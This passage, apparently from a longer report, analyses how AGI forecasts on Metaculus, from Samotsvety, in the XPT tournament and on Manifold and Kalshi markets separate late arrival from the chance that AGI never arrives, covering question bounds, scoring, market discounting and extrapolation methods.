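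Wording alone thus moved the domain experts' median by at least 10 points, in a logically inconsistent direction. Their remainders for 2100 on the two tournament questions, 13% for Bostrom and 5% for advanced AI, differ by only 8 points. That difference could reflect a real belief about how much harder AGI is than the four tests, but it could also come from the phrasing.

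## Metaculus date questions and the bin after the upper bound

On the XPT's date question, anyone who gave "never" more than a 5% chance had no year to enter for the 95th percentile. Metaculus had dealt with that problem before the tournament began by letting forecasters assign probability to dates after the end of the range. *Numerical question updates*, the note that introduced these open bounds, gives the example of a question about supersonic transport, where any outcome after 2030 earned the same points and "can be considered 'never'". Judging by its place in the platform's numbering, the note was published between December 2016 and January 2020.

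The label is wrong for a supersonic airliner that enters service in 2031. *FOReCAst dev.jsonl*, a file of forecasting questions with their outcomes, includes a question on when George R. R. Martin's novel *The Winds of Winter* would come out. It ended in December 2021 as "above_upper_bound". As with SpaceX's booster, the entry would be the same if Martin had abandoned the book.

### From one curve to five

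At first, forecasters could not choose how much probability to put in the bin. They drew a single curve, and Metaculus assigned to the bin whatever part of it lay past the last date. The same update replaced the normal curve with a logistic one, which looks similar but has thicker tails. If m is the curve's midpoint, q its upper quartile (the date with 25% of the probability after it) and B the last date of the range, then

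share after B = 1 / (1 + 3^((B − m) / (q − m)))

If the midpoint is 2040, the upper quartile is 2060 and the range ends in 2100, the share of probability after 2100 is 1/(1 + 27), or 3.6%. A forecaster who saw a 25% chance that AGI would never arrive could not add it to this curve. To put 25% after 2100 with the same midpoint, they would have had to move the upper quartile to 2100, which would have moved the lower quartile to 1980 because the curve is symmetrical.

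Forecasters who thought AGI would probably not arrive within the range could move the curve's midpoint past the last date. Metaculus had chosen the logistic curve partly for this case, because the part still inside the range then rises roughly exponentially. That shape suits someone who expects AGI in 2150, but not someone who thinks AGI will come within twenty years or not at all, whose curve should fall as the years pass.

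The later interface lets forecasters combine up to five weighted logistic curves and push a curve past an open bound, according to Metaculus' help pages. Ben, the imaginary forecaster who thinks AGI will come by 2100 or never, could now give 75% of the weight to curves for arrival and 25% to one beyond the upper bound. He can therefore choose how much probability goes in the bin after the upper bound, but late arrival and never still share that bin.

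### What the bin pays

For an outcome inside the range, Metaculus calculates the log score as

log score = ln(density at the date of arrival)

Density is probability per unit of length, with the whole range counted as one unit. On an evenly spaced range of 60 years, a forecaster who spreads 20% over six years, a tenth of the range, has a density of 2 there and scores 0.69 if AGI arrives in one of them. Putting the same 20% on only three years doubles the density and raises the score to 1.39 if AGI arrives in one of those three. Within the range, then, a more precise forecast scores higher if AGI arrives in the years it favors.

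Beyond the range, precision earns nothing. Metaculus collects no densities there and scores the outcome like a yes-or-no question about whether the date falls after the upper bound, so only the total share counts:

| Share in the bin | Log score if AGI has not arrived by the last date |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | −4.27 |
| 10% | −2.30 |
| 25% | −1.39 |

The scores in the table don't depend on how a forecaster divides the share between late arrival and never, but they depend heavily on the size of the share. Suppose a forecaster raises it from 1.4% to 25% and shrinks the rest of the curve in proportion. The score rises by 2.88 if AGI doesn't arrive by the last date and falls by 0.27 if it does. The larger share therefore gives a higher expected score for anyone who thinks AGI has more than about a 9% chance of not arriving by that date.

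### Waiting to be right about never

A date question can resolve early only if the event happens. To keep this from distorting forecasts, Metaculus averages scores over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Metaculus calls this score truncation and illustrates it with a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without truncation, forecasters could start close to 100% and lower their forecasts later, because early on the question can only resolve Yes.

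A two-year question shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that an event has a 50% chance of happening at the end of the first year and otherwise never happens. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before resolution, the first year's forecast would make up the whole score after a Yes but only half of it after a No. A forecaster who gives probability p in that year would then want to maximise

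½ ln p + ¼ ln(1 − p)

The best answer is p = 67%, although the true chance is 50%. With truncation, the first year's forecast counts for half in both cases, so both terms have a weight of ¼ and the best answer is 50%.

Truncation thus removes a reward for overstating the chance of arrival, but forecasters who believe AGI will never arrive are not proved right any sooner. According to the note on open bounds, date questions still had no "points along the way", and the current system has none either. Each year without AGI makes a forecast of never look better, but Metaculus cannot score the outcome until the last date has passed. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2032 could collect points that year if it arrived, while one who correctly put 90% in the bin after the upper bound on a question that closes in 2199 would die long before it could be scored.

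For users who care only about points they will live to receive, this brings back much of the problem with asking whether AGI will ever arrive. If they expect to live until 2070, they can earn points only if AGI arrives by then, so they do best by placing as much of the curve as possible before 2070. Probably few users think this way, but the incentive is always to put less probability after the upper bound.

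The possibility of extinction also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, since nobody would be left to award points, even at the closing date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives within the question's range, a 5% chance that extinction comes first, and a 5% chance that AGI is permanently banned. These beliefs put 10% in the bin after the upper bound, but the forecaster would maximize their expected score by reporting 5/95, or about 5.3%, because the forecast is scored only if the platform survives.

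### The smallest share a forecaster can give

When a Metaculus date question has an open upper bound, every forecast must put some probability in the bin after it. According to Metaculus' documentation for programmers, a forecast consists of 201 cumulative probabilities spaced across the range. The last of these can be at most 0.999, so at least 0.1% lies after the last date. Each value must also exceed the one before it by at least 0.00005, which over 200 steps puts at least 1% inside the range. Someone certain that AGI will never arrive can therefore put no more than 99% in the bin.

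An older rule may have set a higher minimum. Rust Digger, a directory of software packages for the Rust programming language, reproduces a former specification that kept the values at both bounds between 0.0099 and 0.9901, which looks like a minimum of about 1% at each end. If so, a combined share of 1% or 1.5% in an old forecast might consist mostly of probability that users could not remove.

One of Metaculus' AGI questions also has an open lower bound, which provides a check. In December 2024, its users' combined forecast put 0.4% on "weakly general" AI having arrived before 27 March 2020. Hardly anyone can have believed that by then. The 0.4% presumably came from the minimum probability Metaculus imposes, from the tails of the curves or from forecasts that people had stopped updating. It also shows that Metaculus no longer required every forecast to put at least 1% at each end, because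 otherwise the combined share would have been at least 1%.

The share after 2200 on the same question was 1.0% that month, and the same artificial causes could account for up to two-fifths of it. By July 2025 the share below the lower bound had fallen to 0.1%, exactly the current minimum, while the share after 2200 had risen to 1.5%. Forecasters could therefore have placed most of that 1.5% elsewhere.

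### The "general AI" and "weakly general AI" questions

Metaculus' main AGI question opened in August 2020 and asks when developers will first have devised, tested and publicly announced a general AI system. The system must be a single piece of software that can meet four conditions, each of which at least some humans can meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which keeps a copy of the criteria, and Longterm Wiki's summary of forecasts for AGI describe them:

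- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files.
- It follows written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when connected to suitable robotic hardware.
- It averages at least 90% across a large set of questions in many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, the collection of programming exercises that the XPT also used.

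The Turing test and the model car each require only one demonstration, and Metaculus' administrators decide whether the Turing test was well designed. The XPT's date question had much the same conditions, except that it replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Robots might well learn to assemble things later than software learns to answer questions, which is a reason to expect AGI to arrive late but does not seem to be a reason to expect that it will never arrive.

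Anthony (2020), presumably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, set less demanding criteria in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, with no robot required. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must do what a typical college graduate can easily do, including completing the mathematics section of the SAT college admission test and exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also be able to explain how it works. The median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 in 2022 and January 2026 in 2023.

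Later medians have been steadier. This table also gives the lower and upper quartiles for most readings:

| Reading | General AI | Weakly general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | Oct 2027 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | Aug 2032 | Apr 2028 | Longterm Wiki |
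| June 2026 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Metaculus |

By 5 December 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 29 April 2030 for general AI, about six months earlier than in late October.

The lower quartile for weakly general AI in the October 2026 row is 23 September 2026, a month before the reading. Users' combined forecast therefore gave a 25% chance of arrival by a date that had already passed, even though the question was still open. Some users may have thought an existing system already qualified and Metaculus had yet to confirm it. Others may not have updated their forecasts for a while. Out-of-date forecasts affect the bin after the upper bound as well as the quartiles, although Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

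For general AI, the share of the community's probability after 2199 was 1.7% in February 2025 and 1.4% in August. The community's probability that such a system never arrives was therefore at most 1.4% in August. That is far below the remainders of 13% to 25% on the XPT's Bostrom question, whose horizon was a century earlier.

In the summer of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was five years later than the one for weakly general AI, but forecasters put similar probabilities after the upper bounds, 1.4% for general AI and 1.5% for weakly general AI. If a system that meets the harder tests could also meet the easier ones, a consistent forecaster would put at least as much probability in the bin for the harder question. The 0.1-point gap is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the easier question includes a video game that the harder one lacks and the two had somewhat different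 forecasters. Still, one would expect forecasters to put noticeably more probability on late arrival for the harder question. They may use the bins mostly for catastrophe or a permanent halt, which would stop both kinds of system, or they may not have thought about them much.

The page's design does little to make forecasters consider that AGI may never arrive. Users can list factors that might affect the date, and those listed in December 2026 are labelled "Hastens", "Delays" or "Increases Uncertainty". A factor that would prevent AGI altogether would have to go under one of these labels. The title also uses "when", though adding "if ever" would fit just as well. Metaculus includes those words in another question, about when a government-scale project to build AGI will begin.

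### When the last date moved from 2199 to 2079

In October 2025, the general AI question was still due to close on 24 December 2199. By mid-March 2026, its range ended in 2079, according to copies kept by Longterm Wiki, and its closing date had become 1 January 2080. The range for weakly general AI, the easier milestone, still ran to 2200. Since then, "after the upper bound" has meant after 2079 for general AI and after 2200 for weakly general AI.

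Metaculus may have wanted a finer curve. Two hundred steps spread evenly over 180 years are about eleven months each, which is coarse when users disagree about months. Over 60 years, they are less than four months each. But Metaculus could instead have spaced the dates unevenly, as it does on the weakly general question, where narrow steps in the 2020s and wide ones in the twenty-second century let the range reach 2200 without losing detail in the near term.

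The earlier closing date also makes the scores larger. If AGI arrives in August 2032, twelve years after the question opened, those years are 6.7% of the original period and 20% of the new one. Under truncation, the remaining years count as zero, so the same forecasts earn about three times as many points with the new date. Forecasters who expect AGI never to arrive benefit too, because the platform can award their points in 2080, within the lifetimes of many of today's users.

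The cost is that the bin now holds more kinds of belief:

new bin = arrival from 2080 to 2199 + old bin

The new bin includes some probability that the curve used to show. In August 2025, users' combined forecast put 25% of the probability after December 2041 and 1.4% after 2199. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving, given that it had not yet arrived, was constant between those dates, 12.5% fell after 2079. If that chance instead declined in inverse proportion to the time since August 2025, about 6% did. Moving the bound to the end of 2079 that month would therefore have raised the bin from 1.4% to roughly 6% to 12.5%, even if no user had changed their mind. Someone comparing the two numbers might have wrongly concluded that users had become far more sceptical about AGI.

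The quartiles from October 2026 allow a rough estimate of the present share. The chance that general AI has not arrived falls from 50% in November 2030 to 25% in October 2036. If it keeps halving every six years, about 0.2% is left after 2079, close to the minimum. If instead the time from October 2026 to each halving is about two and a half times the time to the previous one, about 7% is left. Compared with the old bin, a share near 0.2% would set a tighter limit on the probability that general AI never arrives, while one near 7% would set a much looser limit.

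Anna and Ben disagree only about what happens after 2100, so moving the upper bound from 2199 to 2079 hides their disagreement. On the original range, Anna would have put close to the minimum after 2199 and Ben 25%. On the new range, both put about 40% after 2079, and their curves are identical because the 25 points they disagree about are all in the bin after the upper bound.

Metaculus' policy is to edit open questions carefully, because significantly changing their meaning can harm some forecasters' scores. Here, the forecast's meaning changed without the description of AGI having to change. A user who had thought hard about whether AGI would come in the 2090s or the 2150s can no longer gain anything from the answer.

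### The yes-or-no question on parity before 2040

Metaculus also has a much older AGI question, Anthony's (2016) *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, which asks for a single probability rather than a curve. *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market that uses the same test with an earlier deadline, quotes the rules. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The machine and the students may use the internet but may not consult other people.

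In November 2025 the combined forecast was 96%, leaving 4% for late arrival and never together. The general AI question's quartiles from October 2025 imply a probability of between 25% and 50% for a date after 2040. The gap probably comes more from the tests than from the question formats, since a machine can take a written exam without assembling a model car. Treating the 4% as Metaculus' probability that AGI will not arrive by 2040 would rely heavily on the easier test.

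Doubters get their scores sooner with the yes-or-no format. Forecasting closes at the start of 2035 and the question resolves at the start of 2040, so those who say No do not have to wait until 2080. However, the question gives no information about any other year, whereas a date question shows the probability of arrival by every year in its range, including 2040.

The parity question also shows that a combined forecast can hide a lot of disagreement. In October 2024, the median forecast for Yes on Anthony's question was 97.5%, but the mean was 83.2%. Half of the forecasters gave No at most 2.5%. The mean for No was 16.8%, so the other half must have given it at least 31% on average.

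The 1.4% on the general AI question could hide a similar minority, depending on how Metaculus combines the curves. If it takes the median of users' shares, as its help pages describe for forecasts in general, nearly half the forecasters could agree with Ben that there is a 25% chance of AGI never arriving. If it averages the curves, forecasters who put 25% or more after 2199 can have at most about 5% of the total weight, because everyone else puts at least 0.1% there.

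## Forecasts that give never its own number

In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety published each member's answers separately, unlike Metaculus, which shows a combined forecast. Two members also gave a rough probability that AGI would ever arrive.

### Samotsvety's eight forecasters

The research group Epoch had asked Samotsvety to update its forecasts. Eight members estimated the probability of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for knowledge who could also consult experts. A machine that outdoes people at every job but has some telltale quirk might never pass that test if it were read literally, so the group told members to apply the definition "in spirit".

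The table had no column for the probability that AGI would ever arrive. Two members, F1 and F6, gave one in footnotes only because they had no year to enter for 90%. They put the probability between 80% and 90%. The XPT team that answered "never" had faced the same problem at the 95th percentile.

In the table below, the last three columns follow from the members' answers by subtraction and are in percentage points. (Samotsvety's numbering skips F2.)

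| Forecaster | 50% by | 90% by | AGI by 2100 | Not by 2100 | Late arrival | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2034 | no year | 78% | 22 | 2 to 12 | 10 to 20 |
| F3 | 2039 | 2120 | 87% | 13 | 3 to 13 | 0 to 10 |
| F4 | 2039 | 2088 | 93% | 7 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| F5 | 2037 | 2075 | 91% | 9 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| F6 | 2035 | no year | 80% | 20 | 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 |
| F7 | 2037 | 2250 | 80% | 20 | 10 to 20 | 0 to 10 |
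| F8 | 2050 | 2200 | 70% | 30 | 20 to 30 | 0 to 10 |
| F9 | 2060 | 2250 | 67% | 33 | 23 to 33 | 0 to 10 |

F8, for example, gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 90% chance by 2200, so at least 20 of the 30 points left in 2100 are for late arrival. The other 10 could be for late arrival or never. F9 has the largest remainder, 33 points, and at least 23 of them are for late arrival. F1's remainder is only 22 points, but it includes at least as much probability of never as F9's, and perhaps 20 points more. The size of a remainder is therefore a poor guide to the probability of never, even among people who know each other and have discussed the same arguments for weeks.

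F6 and F7 are the pair who resemble Anna and Ben. They might still agree almost completely on whether AGI will ever arrive, with F6 giving it an 89% chance and F7 90%, or they might be as far apart as 80% and 100%.

On average, the eight members put about 19 percentage points on AGI arriving after 2100 or never, and never accounts for between 2.5 and 12 of those points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the six members who named a year by which they thought AGI was 90% likely, since without a separate column for never, they had no reason to say what they thought about the last few points.

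### Why F1 and F6 doubted that AGI would ever come

Both forecasters gave catastrophe as the reason AGI might never arrive. F1 was thinking of unrecoverable disasters and called the estimate very uncertain. F6 pointed to existential risks other than AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). F6 presumably left misalignment out because an AI that could destroy humanity by itself would usually already count as AGI. But F6 also expected the other risks to grow as people used more advanced systems, for instance in the command of nuclear weapons, which would mean that AI short of AGI could help cause the disaster that prevents AGI.

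Neither footnote mentions impossibility, and these two members expected AGI sooner than anyone else in the group. Their even-odds years were 2034 and 2035, and their probabilities for 2030, 39% and 40%, were the group's highest. A reader who took their large probabilities of never as doubt about the technology would wrongly place them among the group's most skeptical members.

As with the XPT team's argument from extinction, the catastrophe would have to come before AGI, and an early date for AGI leaves little time for that. If AGI and catastrophe each have a constant yearly chance, a forecaster with F1's even-odds year of 2034 needs a yearly chance of catastrophe of roughly 0.7% to put 10% on never, and more than twice that to put 20% on it. Without AGI, even the lower rate would add up to about a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2100. F1 could avoid such a high figure by expecting the danger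 to be concentrated in the next few decades, which fits F1's other answers. F1's probability of AGI rises only from 75% by 2050 to 78% by 2100, so if AGI has not come by 2050, F1 gives it a 12% chance over the following fifty years, compared with F6's 43%.

F1's 10 to 20 points are well above the 6% chance that the XPT's experts gave to human extinction by 2100, although a collapse can be permanent without killing everyone. A war over Taiwan, by contrast, was a reason for delay in Samotsvety's notes. The group thought AGI by 2030 was about 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded the island.

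All of this is based on two people and two footnotes. The group's accuracy record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. The group also warned that members with a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to take part.

### The average 90% year

Samotsvety's table ends with averages, including a mean 90% year of 2164. Only six people had named a year, so the calculation was

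(2120 + 2088 + 2075 + 2250 + 2200 + 2250) / 6 ≈ 2164

The mean leaves out F1 and F6, the two who doubted most that AGI would ever come. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same problem with respondents who answered "never", but they were a sixth of its sample, while F1 and F6 are a quarter of this one. The mean probability for 2100, 81%, covers all eight people, so two figures in the same row of the table describe different groups.

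An answer of "N/A" can be included in a median by counting it as later than any year, but not in a mean, because no year can stand in for it. The median 90% year is 2225 if F1 and F6 are counted as later than everyone else, and 2160 if they are left out.

The other option is to average the probabilities and find the year when the average reaches 90%. In 2164 the average is almost certainly still below that. If the probabilities for F7, F8 and F9 rise in straight lines to 90%, they are at about 84%, 83% and 77% in 2164, and F1 and F6 never go above 90%. F3, F4 and F5 would all have to be close to 99% for the average to reach 90%. The average may never reach 90%, since the group's average probability that AGI ever arrives could be as low as 88%.

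Samotsvety also published a 95% interval, 2008 to 2320, for the year by which AGI is 90% likely. The interval starts fifteen years before the meeting because the group calculated it as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which treats the spread as symmetrical.

Another method excluded the possibility that AGI never arrives. In a comment on Samotsvety's post, David Atkinson described fitting a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each member's answers for Epoch's review of AI forecasts. The combined result gave AGI 89% by 2100 and reached 90% in 2104, sixty years before the group's own mean did. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so F1 and F6 got curves on which AGI was certain to arrive. In F1's answers, the chance that AGI has not arrived falls from 61% in 2030 to 25% in 2050. If it kept falling at that rate, as it can on a gamma curve, only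 about 3% would be left in 2100, where F1 had left 22%. A fit to all of F1's answers would have given a figure between the two. Another commenter fitted a line to the members' individual estimates and left out the "N/A" answers.

### A market with separate answers for "after 2040" and never

Samotsvety's forecasters did not set out to measure the chance of never, but a play-money market on Manifold included it as an answer. *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur that a...* is a market on when most AI researchers will agree that someone has built a superintelligent, fairly general AI. A share in the right answer pays one unit of the site's currency, mana, so traders usually read a price of 0.32 as a 32% chance. The market has an answer for each year from 2023 to 2040, and in February 2026 "Some year after 2040" stood at 32% and never at 4%. If those prices are taken at face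 value, traders thought agreement after 2040 was eight times as likely as no agreement at all.

As written, the answer for never covers only the case in which researchers never agree "because such an AI is not possible to create". It leaves out an AI that people could build but never do, whether because of a war, a lasting ban or a loss of interest, so F1 and F6 could not have used it for the catastrophes they had in mind. One trader wanted to bet that humanity would never build superintelligence without also betting that it was impossible, and was told in the comments that the answer included both. The wording stayed the same, so traders who skipped the comments may have been betting on a much narrower claim than those who read them.

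Such an AI could also arrive before researchers agree that it has. The 20 answers with prices add up to only about 87%. A trader's comment quotes another answer, that AGI will end humanity before researchers agree, which probably accounts for the missing 13 points. Those futures don't belong under never, because AGI does arrive in them, even though the agreement never comes. Researchers could also dispute for decades whether an existing system qualifies.

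It is hard to know how seriously traders meant the 4% on "never". In February 2026 the answers for 2023, 2024 and 2025 still totaled 5.6%, more than "never". A later survey could point back to one of those years, but the total suggests that small probabilities in this market of 146 traders are not very precise. Also, as a trader noted in the comments, betting against one answer amounts to betting on all the others, so someone who bets against 2029 also raises the probability of "never", even with no opinion about it.

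### Caps, catch-alls and refunds

Other markets on the same site completely hide the probability that AGI never arrives. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the Metaculus question of that name but ends in 2100. In April 2026 its headline was a single "expected" date of 2036.38, or mid-May 2036.

An average needs a number for every outcome. The market's description has no rule for the case where no system qualifies by 2100, but the natural reading is that this counts as 2100. AGI in 2101, AGI in 2900 and no AGI at all then have the same effect on the average. Anna and Ben, the imaginary forecasters who agree up to 2100, would both have a capped average of about 2066. Anna's true average is about 2079, while Ben has none. Leaving out the 25% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, instead of counting it as 2100, would give both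 an average of about 2055.

The capped average also depends on where the cap is. If traders put 5% on no arrival by 2100, the arrival dates in the remaining 95% must average 2033 for the capped average to be 2036.38. With a cap at 2200, the same beliefs would give an average between 2036 and 2041, depending on how much of the 5% is for arrival in the 2100s. The median would be the same with either cap.

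Still, the figure limits how much probability can lie beyond 2100. Even if all the remaining probability were on arrival in spring 2026, putting more than about 14% at the cap would push the average past 2036.38. That limit covers late arrival and never combined, and with only 23 traders, it is weak evidence of what a wider group would think.

Catch-all answers and refunds are more common than caps of this kind:

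- Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* lists the years from 2024 to 2035 and puts everything else under "Other", which stood at 14% in April 2026. The market stays open until a majority of those polled say yes, so it has no way to resolve as never.
- Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score made up of ten mental abilities, on which GPT-5 reached 58%. In October 2025 traders gave a 70% chance of a release before 2035 and left the other 30% undivided.
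- Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?* resolves as "N/A" if AGI has not arrived by 2050, which cancels the bets. Traders can ignore those futures, so the price of 35% applies only to futures in which AGI comes by then.

### Real-money markets

On Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet dollars, the AGI contracts depend on announcements. One is settled by whether OpenAI itself says it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed that contract's April 2026 prices as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Another contract pays if any company announces AGI. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed its late March prices as 57% before 2030 and 62% before 2031.

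Neither listing has an answer for a later date or for never. The 56% left over on the OpenAI contract covers both, along with other outcomes. Judging by the broader contract, about 13 points of it are for another company announcing AGI by 2030 when OpenAI doesn't, though the two sets of prices are from slightly different dates. More of it may be for a company that has AGI but doesn't announce it, perhaps for legal or commercial reasons.

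An announcement can also come too early. *Forecasting AGI*, an early 2025 survey of these markets, reported a 24% chance on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket, another real-money site, that OpenAI would announce AGI that year. Manifold's traders gave only a 14% chance that AGI would arrive from any developer in the same period. The survey explained the gap by suggesting that OpenAI might declare AGI to promote its products. The same two errors, failing to affirm AGI and affirming it too early, arose with Bostrom as the judge, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in the announcement.

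### Why a bet on never doesn't pay

If AGI never arrives, there will be no date on which a market can establish that it never will. A Manifold trader asked how anyone would tell "after 2040" from never if the question was still open in 2041, and suggested resolving the market to never if someone proved AGI impossible. Such a proof may not exist even if AGI never arrives, and requiring one wouldn't help someone who bet on never because they expected a ban or a catastrophe. Without a proof, the market's creator has to wait or guess.

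A long wait bends prices even when there is a closing date. Suppose that traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. The most they should pay for a share that is certain to return a dollar after T years is 1/1.04^T dollars. Counting from the end of 2026, that gives:

| The share pays at the end of | Most it is worth today |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 85 cents |
| 2050 | 39 cents |
| 2100 | 5.5 cents |
| 2200 | 0.1 cents |
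| Never | nothing |

In a market on whether AGI will arrive by 2100, Yes can pay as soon as AGI arrives, but No pays only in 2100. Anna thinks Yes is three times as likely as No. If she expects a typical arrival around 2050, a Yes share is worth about 29 cents to her (75% of 39 cents) and a No share about 1.4 cents (25% of 5.5 cents), a ratio of about 21 to 1. A trader like her has almost no reason to bet on No, even at a price that looks far too low. Together the two shares are worth about 31 cents to her but cost a dollar, so she would do better to stay out of the market.

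Prices on Kalshi's long contracts can stay wrong because sensible traders have little to gain by correcting them. *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of the exchange's prices, includes a contract that pays a dollar if a supervolcano erupts before 2050. In April 2026 buyers were offering about 20 cents for it. Geologists estimate that giant eruptions of these volcanoes are many thousands of years apart, which would put the chance well under 1%, though the contract may also count a small eruption at one of them. Someone certain that none would erupt could bet against it at 79.9 cents and collect a dollar in 2050, a return of just under 1% a year before any interest the exchange pays on the stake.

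The effect also shows up over two years. PredictMarketCap listed an announcement of AGI before April 2028 at 51% and one before July 2028 at 48%. These prices are inconsistent, because any announcement before April also comes before July. A trader who could deal at those prices could bet on July and against April for 97 cents and be sure to get back at least a dollar. But the guaranteed gain is 3 cents over about two years, and fees or a small gap between buying and selling prices would use it up.

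Low prices for never can persist for the same reason. A trader who thinks the 4% on the Manifold market is far too high can bet against it, which costs 96 mana and pays 100 when researchers agree that superintelligence exists. If that happens in 2035, the profit is less than half a percent a year. Mana can't be put in a bank, but traders can bet it on questions that resolve next month instead. Traders who think 4% is too low can't expect a payout even if they are right. The price might therefore stay the same whether the typical trader believes the chance is 1% or 10%.

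Fear of extinction distorts prices here, as it does forecasts on Metaculus. One trader pointed out that anybody who expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity should bet on "after 2040", because if people are alive to collect, superintelligence probably came late. Suppose a trader gives 40% to agreement by 2040, 20% to agreement after 2040 and 40% to extinction. Bets can pay out only in the first two outcomes, so this trader's fair price for "after 2040" is 20/60, or 33%. That is almost exactly the market price, even though the trader gives late agreement only a 20% chance.

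Traders can avoid the wait by selling their shares. One trader, replying to a question about the extinction answer, said it is enough to predict that other people will push the price up to 10%. This makes a bet on never possible in practice, but it rewards traders for predicting other traders' opinions. Reciprocal scoring similarly rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecasts, but the organiser chooses that team, whereas nobody vets the next buyer on a prediction market.

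Long bets also depend on people staying around to settle them. In the spring of 2025, when Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had less than a year left to run, traders learned that the creator of that market and its sister markets had deleted their account. A commenter proposed settling them by the rules of a different market, based on a Turing test. People who had bet on the original description might therefore have their bets settled under a different definition of AGI.

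Some questions about whether something will ever happen have a natural end. The *kalshi scraper* data include a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars, which runs until August 2099 or Musk's death, whichever comes first. Someone who correctly bets that he will never go can therefore expect to be paid within a few decades. A bet that AGI will never arrive could be settled only by the end of humanity, after which nobody could be paid.

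## Ways to divide the remainder between late arrival and never

Most of the tournament, platform and market forecasts leave some probability beyond their horizon, but few show how much of it is the probability that AGI never arrives. The table compares the main cases. The two XPT rows give the superforecasters' medians.

| Case | Format | Horizon | Beyond the horizon | What it shows about never |
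|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, Bostrom affirms AGI (2022) | Probabilities for set years | 2100 | 25.2% | At most 25.2%, if Bostrom's verdict matches the facts |
| XPT, advanced AI (2022) | Years for 5%, 50% and 95% | 2120 | 5% | At most 5%, for anyone who could honestly name a year for 95% |
| Metaculus, general AI (February 2025) | Curve with an open upper bound | 2199 | 1.7% | At most 1.7% |
| Samotsvety (January 2023) | Probabilities for set years, and years for set probabilities | 2100 | 19% on average | 10% to 20% for two members, at most 10% for the other six |
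| Manifold, agreement on superintelligence (February 2026) | A price for each year, for later and for never | 2040 | 36% | 4%, but as worded only for impossibility |
| Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question (April 2026) | One expected date | 2100 | At most about 14% | At most about 14% |

An analyst can divide a remainder further only by adding an assumption or asking the forecasters a new question. The superforecasters' answers on the Bostrom question are a good test case because their 25.2% remainder is large enough for the choice of method to matter. For simplicity, this example assumes that Bostrom's verdict always matches the facts.

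### Extending the curve past 2100

The hazard rate is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The simplest way to extend a forecast is to assume that this rate stays the same. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' probability of no AGI falls from 79.5% to 25.2%, so the rate is

h = ln(79.5 / 25.2) / 50 ≈ 2.3% a year

This curve, the same one that matched TIME's midpoint of 2070, gives an 8.0% probability that there is still no AGI in 2150. It gives zero probability that AGI never arrives, because it assumes that the rate stays constant forever.

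Samotsvety's members also gave the year by which they thought AGI was 90% likely, so their answers can be used to check this method. For the six members who had not reached 90% by 2100, the table below extends each one's 2050–2100 hazard rate past 2100 and compares the result with the member's own answer.

| Member | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | 90% year at a constant rate | Member's own 90% year |
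|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 70% | 87% | 2116 | 2120 |
| F8 | 50% | 70% | 2208 | 2200 |
| F9 | 44% | 67% | 2213 | 2250 |
| F7 | 65% | 80% | 2162 | 2250 |
| F6 | 65% | 80% | 2162 | none |
| F1 | 75% | 78% | 2408 | none |

The method works well for F3 and F8, but its date for F7 is 88 years too early. It also produces a date for F1 and F6, who had no year to enter for 90%, and it gives F6 and F7 the same date because their answers for 2050 and 2100 are identical.

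More flexible curves have the same problem if they must end at 100%. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts includes one by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to those two points, and the resulting curve reaches 90% in 2241. But the two points are equally consistent with a 20% chance that transformative AI never arrives. The review warns that such extrapolations will miss important parts of what people believe.

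### A model with a share for never

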